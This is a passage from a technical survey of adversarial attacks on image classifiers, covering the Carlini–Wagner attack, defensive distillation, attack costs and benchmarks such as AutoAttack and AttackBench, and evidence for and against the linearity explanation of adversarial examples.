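The theorem explains the main advantage and limitation of cross-entropy in a targeted attack. In D₁, each step lowers the current class's logit and raises the target's at nearly full strength. When Ozbulak and colleagues gave every cost function the same amount of perturbation per step, cross-entropy needed the fewest iterations on ImageNet. In D₃, the target's logit levels off, whereas an attack that raises this logit directly can keep increasing it. Taking the sign of the gradient lets the attack make progress further into D₃, but only until every gradient entry rounds to zero. In a two-dimensional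 example, the gradient was still exactly zero in an area in the middle of the target class.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner avoided these problems by changing the cost. Their 2016 attack returns to the approach of the L-BFGS attack: it is targeted, looks for the smallest perturbation and leaves the search to a general-purpose optimiser. It minimises

‖r‖² + c · f(x + r)

where f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is "fox", f is 2. Its gradient is ∇z_cat − ∇z_fox, with a weight of exactly 1 however confident the network is. This is also what the cross-entropy gradient approaches in D₁, so the two costs behave alike early in a targeted attack and differ later.

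The attacker sets a confidence level κ, and f stops falling once the target class leads every other class by κ. With κ = 0, f is flat beyond the decision boundary, so the optimiser only shrinks the perturbation there. A larger κ gives an image that the network misclassifies more confidently.

Carlini and Wagner use a change of variables to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. They set each pixel to (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and let the optimiser vary w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays within its limits, so the attack can use any optimiser, even one that cannot handle limits. The change of variables made little difference to the size of the perturbation. With random targets on MNIST, its average L2 norm was 3.47, compared with 3.41 when they clipped the pixels after every step.

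"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" uses the Adam optimiser, which sets a separate step length for each coordinate from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good perturbations, but Adam found them much faster. None of the three estimates the full curvature matrix, so the quasi-Newton method (L-BFGS) used in the 2013 attack was apparently not essential.

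An outer search looks for the smallest c that still produces the target label. On MNIST, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1. It always worked with c above 1, but the perturbations were larger. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one for any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

The perturbations are so small that rounding pixels to the 256 levels of an image file can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner round the result and, if the attack then fails, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. They also restart the search from random points no farther from the original than the closest adversarial example found so far, which lowers the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum.

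### Comparing seven costs

Carlini and Wagner chose this cost function after testing seven candidates on 1,000 random cases. For each candidate, they ran 20 rounds of the search over c, with 10,000 Adam iterations in each round. The table gives the MNIST results for random targets with the change of variables. The average norms include only successful attacks.

| Cost | Success rate | Average L2 norm |
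|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| Highest other probability minus the target's | 44% | 3.22 |
| Smoothed version of that difference | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| A logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Highest other logit minus the target's | 100% | 3.47 |
| Smoothed version of that difference | 100% | 3.53 |

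Both logit costs always succeeded, with perturbations about a fifth smaller than those from cross-entropy. Three of the costs based on probabilities failed on around half of the cases, although Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven. The low average norms for those three costs are not comparable with the others, because they probably come from the easier cases.

Carlini and Wagner explain the differences through the constant c. A cost based on the target's probability is almost flat at the original image, so c has to be very large before the optimiser moves. The cost becomes steep near the boundary, where the same c makes it far outweigh the penalty on the perturbation's size. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

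This explanation fits the shortfall cost, for which the average c was a million. Carlini and Wagner also apply it to cross-entropy, where it is harder to accept because the gradient for an unlikely target starts near its full size. The printed formula for the logarithmic cost, −log(2p_t − 2), takes the logarithm of a negative number. If they meant −log(2p_t), the cost differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and has the same gradient, yet the table shows clearly smaller perturbations for it. The experiment is good evidence that costs based on logits work better than costs based on differences between probabilities, but weaker evidence that they work better than cross-entropy.

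### Defensive distillation

The attack's best-known result concerns a defence called defensive distillation. According to its designers, it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It works as follows:

1. Train a network while dividing its logits by a constant T, the "temperature", before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities this network gives for each training image, still at temperature T.
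3. Train a second network of the same shape to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

The second network learns to produce logits large enough to offset the division by T. Removing the division makes the softmax inputs about T times larger than usual. With T = 100, the average sum of the absolute logits rose from 5.8 to 482. The network then gives its predicted class a probability of almost exactly 1, and in most cases the other probabilities round to zero in single precision.

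Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure of the L-BFGS attack on distilled networks to gradients that round to zero. In exact arithmetic, a targeted attack should not start with gradients this small, but they can become zero if the software rounds the target's probability to zero before taking the logarithm. Carlini and Wagner found that the same optimiser worked again with their logit cost, and that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also repair the attack. This division did not help FGSM, and they could not explain why.

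Their own attack reached every target on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, in all three norms they tested. They conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. This holds for the success rate, but the attack needed larger perturbations on distilled networks. With random targets, the average L2 norm rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

The temperature experiments show more directly that the defence mainly disabled particular attacks. In the original evaluation on MNIST, the attack success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Under the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, the average distance to an adversarial example was almost uncorrelated with temperature (correlation −0.05).

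Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary network with a high confidence level κ and tried the resulting images on the distilled one. Practically all of them transferred at κ = 40, whereas κ = 20 had been enough between two ordinary networks.

### Large logits without distillation

A network can have very large logits for other reasons. Croce and Hein examined a defended CIFAR-10 network for which nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. PGD was almost completely ineffective against it. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's decisions, made the attack effective.

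Yu and colleagues report that a network with the same defence classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 79.12% under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. With the Carlini–Wagner cost, the same number of steps lowered its accuracy to 40.07%, close to the 39.77% accuracy under a much longer combination of attacks.

This case is extreme. The Carlini–Wagner cost was also stronger on 11 of the other 14 CIFAR-10 networks tested under the L-infinity norm, but by less than three percentage points each time. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger on all five MNIST networks, possibly because the logit cost uses only two classes at a time. Yu and Xu limited the number of logits that contributed to the cross-entropy gradient and found that the attack grew stronger as they included more.

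The logit cost also depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divide the gap between the true class and the highest other class by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that any common factor cancels. Averaged over 43 defended networks, accuracy under their improved version of PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner cost and 48.53% with this ratio. Yu and Xu keep cross-entropy, which uses all the logits, but rescale the logits at every step so that the two largest differ by 1.

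### A cost whose gradient starts at zero

In all these cases the exact gradient is useful, although its size or rounding can cause problems. For one cost, however, the exact gradient at the original image is always zero. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), Miyato, Maeda and colleagues wanted to train networks on images without labels, so they could not use the loss for the true label. They instead looked for the perturbation that most changes the network's own prediction, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise, so it is at its minimum at the original image.

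With no perturbation, the two predictions being compared are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The gradient formula also shows this, because it multiplies each logit gradient by the change in that class's probability under the perturbation, which is zero at r = 0. FGSM applied to this cost would leave the image unchanged, even at higher numerical precision.

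The attack needs the curvature of the divergence because, for a small perturbation r, the divergence is about ½ rᵀHr, where H is its Hessian at the original image. Under an L2 budget, the best r points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the divergence curves upwards most.

To avoid computing H, Miyato and colleagues use power iteration. Multiplying a random vector by H again and again, and rescaling it each time, turns it towards this eigenvector. They get each product from a single gradient:

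1. Choose a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image a tiny distance ξ along d and compute the gradient of the divergence there. Because the gradient at the original image is zero, this is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new d. Repeat if necessary.
4. Return εd as the perturbation.

One round was enough in their experiments, and a follow-up, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), reports the same on several benchmarks. The method still linearises the gradient, but it has to perturb the original image before it can get any useful information.

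The quadratic approximation gives the same value for r and −r, so for a two-class linear classifier it has two best directions, the weight vector and its opposite. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) shows that the true divergences differ only in the third-order term, and that for small perturbations the step towards the decision boundary gives the larger divergence. If the logit is 2 and the perturbation shifts it by 0.5, the approximation gives 0.0131 in both directions, while the true divergence is 0.0149 towards the boundary and 0.0116 away from it.

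## The cost of each attack in passes, time and perturbation size

The number of gradient evaluations per image does not depend on hardware, but it leaves out how large a perturbation the attack finds.

### Cost formulas

FGSM uses one gradient evaluation. The basic iterative method and PGD use one per step, so their total is the number of steps times the number of restarts.

The L-BFGS attack runs a full optimisation for every value of c, so its total number of evaluations is the number of values of c, times the iterations per value, times the evaluations per iteration. Each iteration takes at least one evaluation, and more when the optimiser rejects a full step and tries another length. The Carlini–Wagner attack also searches over c, but its optimiser, Adam, uses exactly one evaluation per iteration.

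With more than two classes, DeepFool needs the gradient of every class's logit to find the nearest boundary. One forward pass gives all the logits, but each gradient takes its own backward pass, so an iteration with ten classes takes one forward pass and ten backward passes.

| Attack | Cost for one image | Example settings | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | none | 1 gradient evaluation |
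| PGD | steps × restarts | 40 steps, one start | 40 gradient evaluations |
| DeepFool | iterations × classes, in backward passes | 3 iterations, 10 classes | 3 forward and 30 backward passes |
| L-BFGS attack | values of c × iterations × evaluations per iteration | 10 values, 50 iterations | at least 500 gradient evaluations |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | values of c × iterations | 9 values, 250 iterations | 2,250 gradient evaluations |

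These settings are illustrative, and other choices can change the totals a lot. Twenty restarts would raise PGD's total from 40 to 800. When Carlini and Wagner compared seven objective functions, they ran 20 rounds of 10,000 iterations, or 200,000 gradient evaluations, per image for each function. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, DeepFool would need 1,000 backward passes per iteration if it tested every class. The version in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* therefore lets the user limit the number of classes and iterations.

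The formulas do not include the computation needed to choose the settings. Trying four step sizes for PGD multiplies its computation by four, and measuring accuracy at ten perturbation budgets multiplies it by ten. A minimum-norm attack covers every budget in one run, and FGSM needs only one more forward pass for each new budget.

### The 2015 timings

In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed DeepFool against FGSM and the L-BFGS attack. They ran the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on a mid-2015 MacBook Pro without GPU acceleration, and the ImageNet networks on a GTX 750 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The table gives the time per image, followed by the average ratio of the perturbation's L2 norm to the image's.

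| Network and data | FGSM | DeepFool | L-BFGS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20 ms, 1.0 | 110 ms, 0.20 | over 4 s, 0.25 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10 ms, 0.39 | 50 ms, 0.11 | over 2 s, 0.12 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 180 ms, 0.12 | 1,100 ms, 0.023 | over 50 s, 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 50 ms, 0.13 | 220 ms, 0.030 | over 7 s, 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 50 ms, 0.035 | 510 ms, 0.0027 | not reported |
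| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 80 ms, 0.047 | 800 ms, 0.0019 | not reported |

The L-BFGS attack took at least 140 times as long as FGSM on every network tested, and over 270 times as long on NIN. DeepFool took four to six times as long as FGSM on the smaller networks and ten times as long on the ImageNet networks. It also found slightly smaller perturbations than the L-BFGS attack, perhaps partly because it accepts any wrong label, whereas the L-BFGS attack aims for a chosen one.

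The times do not match the pass counts. Two DeepFool iterations with ten classes take 20 backward passes, while FGSM takes a single gradient evaluation, so DeepFool should take much more than four to six times as long. Fixed overheads or computing several gradients in one batch would narrow the gap. The ImageNet times suggest that DeepFool tested only a few of the 1,000 classes.

On LeNet, FGSM's perturbation of an MNIST digit had, on average, the same norm as the digit itself. The choice of norm partly explains this apparently very poor result.

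### Why the L2 norm handicaps a sign attack

Suppose a linear classifier has two classes, n pixels, a margin m and an input gradient g for that margin. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has an L2 norm of m/‖g‖₂. A sign attack reaches the boundary when ε is m/‖g‖₁, which is the smallest possible L-infinity norm. But it changes every pixel by ε, so its L2 norm is ε√n. Dividing this by the shortest L2 norm gives

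√n · ‖g‖₂ / ‖g‖₁

This ratio is 1 only if all gradient entries have the same absolute value. For the gradient (6, −3, 2) from the earlier example, it is 1.10. If a tenth of the pixels have equally large entries and the rest are close to zero, it is about 3.2. A sign attack that is optimal in the L∞ norm can therefore need a perturbation about three times as large as an L2 attack's when both are measured in the L2 norm.

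Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran the L-infinity version of DeepFool, which gives a fairer comparison. The middle columns below show the largest change to any pixel as a fraction of the image's largest pixel value.

| Network and data | DeepFool, L-infinity | FGSM, L-infinity | FGSM ÷ DeepFool, L-infinity | FGSM ÷ DeepFool, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
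| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 | 4.3 |

DeepFool still found smaller perturbations on all four networks, but its advantage shrank, by more than half on LeNet for CIFAR-10.

Some of the remaining gap arises because FGSM's ε is the size needed to fool the classifier on 90% of the images, while DeepFool's figure is an average. If the smallest perturbations that work were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, an ideal attack would average 0.10 but need 0.18 to reach 90% of the images.

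### Are sign steps slow?

Ozbulak and colleagues argue that attacks using the sign of the gradient are slow. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 network and counted the iterations until the network predicted the target label. In one experiment, they multiplied every update by a constant, 0.0005. In the other, they rescaled each update so that the absolute changes to all pixel values added up to 5.

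| Update | Iterations, equal multiplier | Iterations, equal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Raw cross-entropy gradient | 114 | 55 |
| Gradient of the target's logit | 134 | 80 |
| Carlini–Wagner cost | 126 | 95 |

In the first experiment, which used an equal multiplier for all the updates, a sign step moved every pixel value by 0.0005, about an eighth of a brightness step. Ozbulak and colleagues found that this was a much larger change than the other updates made, so the experiment does not show that the sign gives a better direction. They therefore prefer the second experiment, in which the sign update was the slowest of the four.

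The second experiment is also biased, because it holds the L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes) equal. Under an L1 limit, a sign step is wasteful because it changes every pixel, including those that hardly affect the loss. The table shows how much one step raises a linear loss with gradient (6, −3, 2) when different measures of the step are set to 1.

| Measure set to 1 | Sign step | Raw gradient step |
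|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (L1) | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| L2 norm | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| Largest change (L-infinity) | 11.0 | 8.2 |

On a linear loss, the raw gradient never needs a larger perturbation than the sign when size is measured in L1 or L2, and the sign never needs a larger one in L-infinity. The second experiment measured perturbations in L1, so its ordering is expected. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that sign updates produced much smaller perturbations in the L-infinity norm.

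An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values, so a sign step with an L1 norm of 5 changes each value by 0.000033. After 116 such steps, no value has moved by more than one brightness step out of 255. A sign attack with a typical L-infinity budget could take far larger steps. The experiment shows that sign steps use an L1 budget inefficiently, but this is no reason to avoid them under an L-infinity budget.

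Ozbulak and colleagues use the raw-gradient update to represent the L-BFGS attack, but their update doesn't store gradient pairs, estimate curvature or search over c. Its 55 iterations therefore also don't measure how many the L-BFGS attack needs. Curvature estimates might reduce the iterations in each run, but the full attack needs many runs to search over c.

They also timed the updates and found that the Carlini–Wagner loss function took only about 3% longer to compute than the fastest alternative. They concluded that the attack is slow because of its extensive search.

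### Replacing the search with one run

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) avoids this search. Pintor and colleagues designed it to adjust the allowed perturbation size ε while the attack runs, for any of four norms. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, and the gradient of this gap.
2. If the attack has not yet succeeded, set ε to the current perturbation size plus a linear estimate, like DeepFool's, of the distance still to go. After the first success, shrink ε by a small percentage whenever the current image fools the network, and enlarge it whenever it does not.
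3. Take a gradient step of a set L2 length to reduce the gap, then return to within ε and to valid pixel values.

The percentages and step lengths shrink over time, so the image moves back and forth across the boundary in ever smaller steps. The attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation. It needs one gradient evaluation per iteration and has no outer loop.

Pintor and colleagues gave each attack about 1,000 forward passes per run and recorded how many it needed to get within 10% of its own final median perturbation size. On an undefended MNIST network under the L2 norm, FMN needed 16 passes and reached a median norm of 1.41, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 110 and reached 1.49. DDN, an older L2 attack that also adapts ε as it runs, needed 12 and reached 1.46. Because this measure compares each attack with its own final result, an attack that quickly settles on a poor solution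 also looks fast, so the perturbation sizes matter as well.

The good results also required tuning. Pintor and colleagues ran every attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the best result. For FMN this meant 12 runs, or 12,000 gradient evaluations per image. With one setting for all images, FMN's median perturbation on the same network rose to 1.61, while DDN's rose only to 1.47.

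The time per pass can also vary between attacks. Against a defended CIFAR-10 network under the L-infinity norm, FMN took 25 milliseconds per forward pass and FAB took 85 on the same graphics card. FAB computes gradients for all classes, so counting only forward passes makes it look faster than it is.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack needs less tuning because its settings are all fixed in advance. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks and count it as successful on an image if any of the four fools the model. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size, so the user sets only the number of iterations. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the iterations. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and continues from the image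 with the highest loss so far.

| Component | Runs × iterations | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted | 1 × 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD with the logit ratio, targeted | 9 × 100 | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 | at least 900 | at least 900 |
| Square Attack, a random search without gradients | 1 × 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

An image that goes through all four attacks takes at least 8,800 passes. The two targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. This limit matters for FAB because its untargeted version needs a gradient for every class, which makes it impractical on ImageNet.

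Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 defended models, and for all but one they found lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. For the exception, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.03 points higher than reported, but the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient evaluations per image.

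Later work tried to make AutoAttack faster. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) adds ten iterations of SuperDeepFool before the four existing attacks, which remain available for images that resist it, and reports that the combination runs up to twice as fast. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) replaces the ensemble. On nearly 50 defended models, it reduced forward passes by a factor of 10.4 and backward passes by a factor of 5.4, with measured accuracy 0.1 percentage points lower on average. The original AutoAttack is still in use, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which describes it as a popular benchmark.

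### Comparing attacks with equal budgets

AttackBench limits every attack to 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 gradient evaluations. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks this way. If an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark stops it and keeps the smallest successful perturbation found so far. To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm attacks, the benchmark reruns the fixed-budget attacks with different values of ε, first doubling or halving ε and then bisecting.

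The benchmark scores each attack against an "empirical best", the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Let ε₀ be the size of the largest of these perturbations. An attack earns credit on an image for the amount by which its perturbation is smaller than ε₀. Its "optimality" is its total credit divided by the total credit of the empirical best.

For example, suppose the best perturbation sizes for two images are 0.02 and 0.04, and an attack finds 0.03 and 0.05. Then ε₀ is 0.04, the attack gets 0.01 and the empirical best gets 0.02, so the score is 50%. Now add a third image for which both find 0.20. With ε₀ at 0.20, the attack gets 0.32 out of 0.34, and its score rises to 94%. One very robust image can make the score high despite large differences on the others, so scores are easier to compare within a network than between networks.

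The table gives L-infinity results for CIFAR-10. The last column averages the scores over five networks, four of them defended.

| Attack | Passes, undefended network | Optimality, undefended network | Optimality, one adversarially trained network | Average optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 1,896 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 1,990 | 98.4% | 98.0% | 94.6% |
| PGD | 1,990 | 96.9% | 95.9% | 93.2% |
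| FMN | 2,000 | 97.0% | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| DeepFool | 95 | 67.0% | 59.7% | 46.8% |
| FGSM | 60 | 56.2% | 60.3% | 62.9% |

The iterative attacks that used nearly the whole budget came close to the empirical best on both networks. FGSM used 60 passes because the benchmark reran it for about 20 values of ε. The gradient is the same for every ε, so all but the first of its backward passes were redundant.

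DeepFool beat FGSM on the undefended network, as it had in 2015, but did worse on average. This is mainly because DeepFool scored only 0.9%, against 51.8% for FGSM, on a network whose defence makes gradients uninformative. Unlike FGSM, DeepFool depends on the gradient's size.

An attack's implementation can affect its cost and score as much as the choice of algorithm. On the undefended network, two libraries' versions of FGSM used the same number of passes and got the same score, but one took almost four times as long. Under the L2 norm, the original DeepFool code averaged 4 forward and 24 backward passes and scored 67.2%, while another library's version used all 2,000 allowed passes and scored 47.9%. On ImageNet, under the L-infinity norm, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1% and a reimplementation scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy while the reimplementation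 used the logit ratio by default.

AttackBench does not include the 2013 L-BFGS attack, so it cannot update that part of the 2015 comparison. Its empirical best also takes far more computation than any attack in the table. For L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, it combines 33 implementations, each using up to 2,000 passes per image, or up to 66,000 in total.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench to choose reliable attacks for robustness tests. Scionis and colleagues extend the method from single attacks to ensembles that share one budget. If four attacks split 2,000 passes equally, each gets 500, so adding an attack shortens the runs of the others. The best choice also depends on the model, because an attack that comes close to the empirical best on one defence may fall well short of it on another.

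## Whether the success of linear attacks shows that networks are linear

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by treating networks as nearly linear. The attack fooled a wide variety of models, which they took as evidence that linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples. Researchers still rely on this inference. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper about altering images so that models trained on them perform badly, measures how linear a network is by how much accuracy it loses under FGSM.

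The inference combines three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The sign of the input gradient is a harmful direction, so a step of size ε along it changes the label.
- The network is nearly linear over the whole step, so the tangent at the original image is still accurate at the far end.
- This near-linearity is what makes the network vulnerable, so a less linear network would resist small perturbations.

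FGSM's success directly supports only the claim about direction, because the attack can also fool a curved network if most of the gradient's signs stay the same.

The attack's failures are better evidence about linearity than its successes. In a linear classifier, the images with a given label form a convex region, so an image that has lost its correct label can't regain it further along the same line. Yet in the ImageNet tests by Kurakin and colleagues, doubling ε from 8 to 16 brightness steps made the one-step targeted attack slightly less successful. This is hard to reconcile with logits that are linear over the whole step.

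### How straight the path is

Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a handwritten 4 forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network against the step size ε. The logits were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges of ε.

A maxout network consists of linear pieces, so its logits are piecewise linear along any line in input space. The plot is informative because the pieces look long, but it covers only one image. The wide ranges of wrong labels are good evidence against the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed, but weaker evidence for linearity, because a curved function can also stay on the wrong side of a boundary over a long distance.

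Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to count the pieces exactly. Their algorithm follows a straight line between two images through a ReLU network, layer by layer, and finds every point where a unit switches on or off. They applied it to the line from a test image to its FGSM example, and to lines of the same length in random directions.

The FGSM lines crossed many linear pieces. For a normally trained network, they crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as the random lines. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM line crossed no more pieces per unit of distance than a random one. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that an image and its adversarial example do not lie on the same linear piece, and that adversarial directions are unusually nonlinear.

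The linear explanation could still hold if the path from the original image crosses many linear pieces, because a line made of short pieces is nearly straight when all the pieces have similar slopes. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this possibility by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece along the path. The mean error was above 250%, which they take as further evidence against the explanation.

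That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which gradient Sotoudeh and Thakur used. They describe it as the one FGSM uses, which is normally the gradient of the loss. This gradient changes during an attack even when the logits are linear, because its size depends on the network's confidence. In the earlier 784-pixel example, the logit falls in a straight line, but the loss gradient grows to seven times its original size, and its average error over the step is more than 300%. If they used the gradients of the logits instead, their result is strong evidence against near-linearity.

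### How far the tangent holds

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *How Local Is Local Enough?* by measuring a network's internal output instead of its loss. They tested image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs by increasing amounts and compared the movement of the embedding with the tangent's prediction. For each photograph, they recorded the perturbation size at which the two first differed by more than 10% in length or direction.

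In random directions, the tangent approximation failed at a median perturbation size of between 0.05 and 0.31 brightness steps per pixel (root mean square) for the seven main encoders. A common FGSM budget of 8 brightness steps is at least 25 times larger. In each encoder's most sensitive direction, the approximation failed at even smaller perturbations. After a perturbation of about one brightness step, the embedding had typically moved less than a fifth of the predicted distance.

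Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested two methods that rely on linearisation. One of these, ODIN, detects images unlike a network's training data. It changes each image by one small step along the sign of a gradient, much as FGSM does. On at least 93% of images, its step of 0.357 brightness levels was too long for the tangent to be accurate. The score it was meant to change still moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of them, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount, depending on the network and the set of images.

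DeepFool needs the size of the change to the input as well as its direction. If the four classifiers that Szymkowiak and colleagues tested had been linear, DeepFool's first step would have changed every label. It changed between 8.5% and 39.4% of them, even though the step was typically smaller than the rounding error of an image file. DeepFool succeeds because it corrects the step at the next iteration. They conclude that a method's success does not show that its linear prediction was valid.

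*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a milder departure from linearity in systems that use a diffusion model. Their decision boundary was approximately flat overall but deviated slightly at the scale of standard attacks. The paper tests whether attacks exploit that deviation by mixing a known adversarial direction with random noise in different proportions. Directions found by an optimiser did more damage than these mixtures, even when both were equally well aligned with the known direction, so the damage depended on more than alignment.

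### One step is enough for random networks

The strongest support for near-linearity comes from theorems about networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ · x)

where the sum runs over k hidden units. Each aⱼ is 1 or −1 at random, each wⱼ is a random vector of length about 1, and ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The sign of f gives the label. The input x has d entries and length √d, so a typical entry has size 1.

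For a smooth ψ, the proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output f(x) has a size of about 1, however large d is. The hidden units' contributions have random signs and mostly cancel.
2. The gradient of f also has a length of about 1.
3. The curvature of f is at most about 1/√d in any direction, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The first two facts imply that a step of constant length along the gradient, or against it if f is positive, should be enough to change the sign of f. The third implies that the gradient hardly changes during such a step, so the linear prediction is accurate. The step is tiny compared with the input. A step of length 2 is 7% of the input's length for an MNIST digit and 0.5% for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

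ReLU has a kink at zero, where its curvature is not defined, so Bubeck and colleagues instead bound how many units can switch on or off. For the colour image and a step of length 2, their bound gives each unit at most about a 2.5% chance of ending the step in a different state.

The theorems require networks that are not exponentially wide, and the ReLU version also requires somewhat more hidden units than inputs. In experiments with one hidden layer, a gradient step changed the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples once d and k were above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly at larger sizes. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the theory to deeper networks.

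Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader class of activation functions. They prove near-linearity only along the gradient, which is all the attack needs. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the output, so it is not an independent direction. However, the gradient at x depends on the hidden units' states only through the products wⱼ · x. Montanari and Wu therefore fix these products, which leaves the parts of the weight vectors perpendicular to x random, and calculate the output after the step from those parts.

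Bubeck and colleagues call their theorems a theoretical confirmation of the linear hypothesis. The theorems confirm that near-linearity can make a network vulnerable to a single step. But they assume random weights, as in a network before training, and training can greatly shorten the range over which the tangent is accurate. The table gives the median perturbation size, in brightness steps, at which the tangent failed in the tests by Szymkowiak and colleagues.

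| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 13.2 | 0.12 |
| ViT-S/16 | 6.9 | 0.16 |

The ResNet-50 was already far from linear before training. In smaller ResNets, the range before training was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so results for two-layer networks may be weak evidence about deep networks.

Montanari and Wu cite one result for trained two-layer networks, but it requires no more than about √d training images. For MNIST digits, that would be 28 images.

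### Evidence that linearity is the cause

Even if a network were perfectly linear, its vulnerability might have another cause. To link vulnerability to linearity, Goodfellow and colleagues compared ordinary networks with a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only near particular points in the space of images. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network. The RBF network's average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network.

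The RBF network was much less confident when it was wrong, but it was still wrong more than half the time. Its confidence is also on a different scale, because with ten classes the highest softmax probability can't be below 10%, whereas this RBF network's outputs can all be close to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks with similar units, but those that resisted adversarial perturbations had high error rates even on their training images.

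They also used the linear explanation to account for transfer. They proposed that all networks trained on the same data make the same mistakes because they resemble the linear classifier one would learn from that data. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave those that fooled it to two shallow models.

| Second model | Chose the maxout network's wrong class | Chose it when both models were wrong |
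|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression, a linear classifier | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

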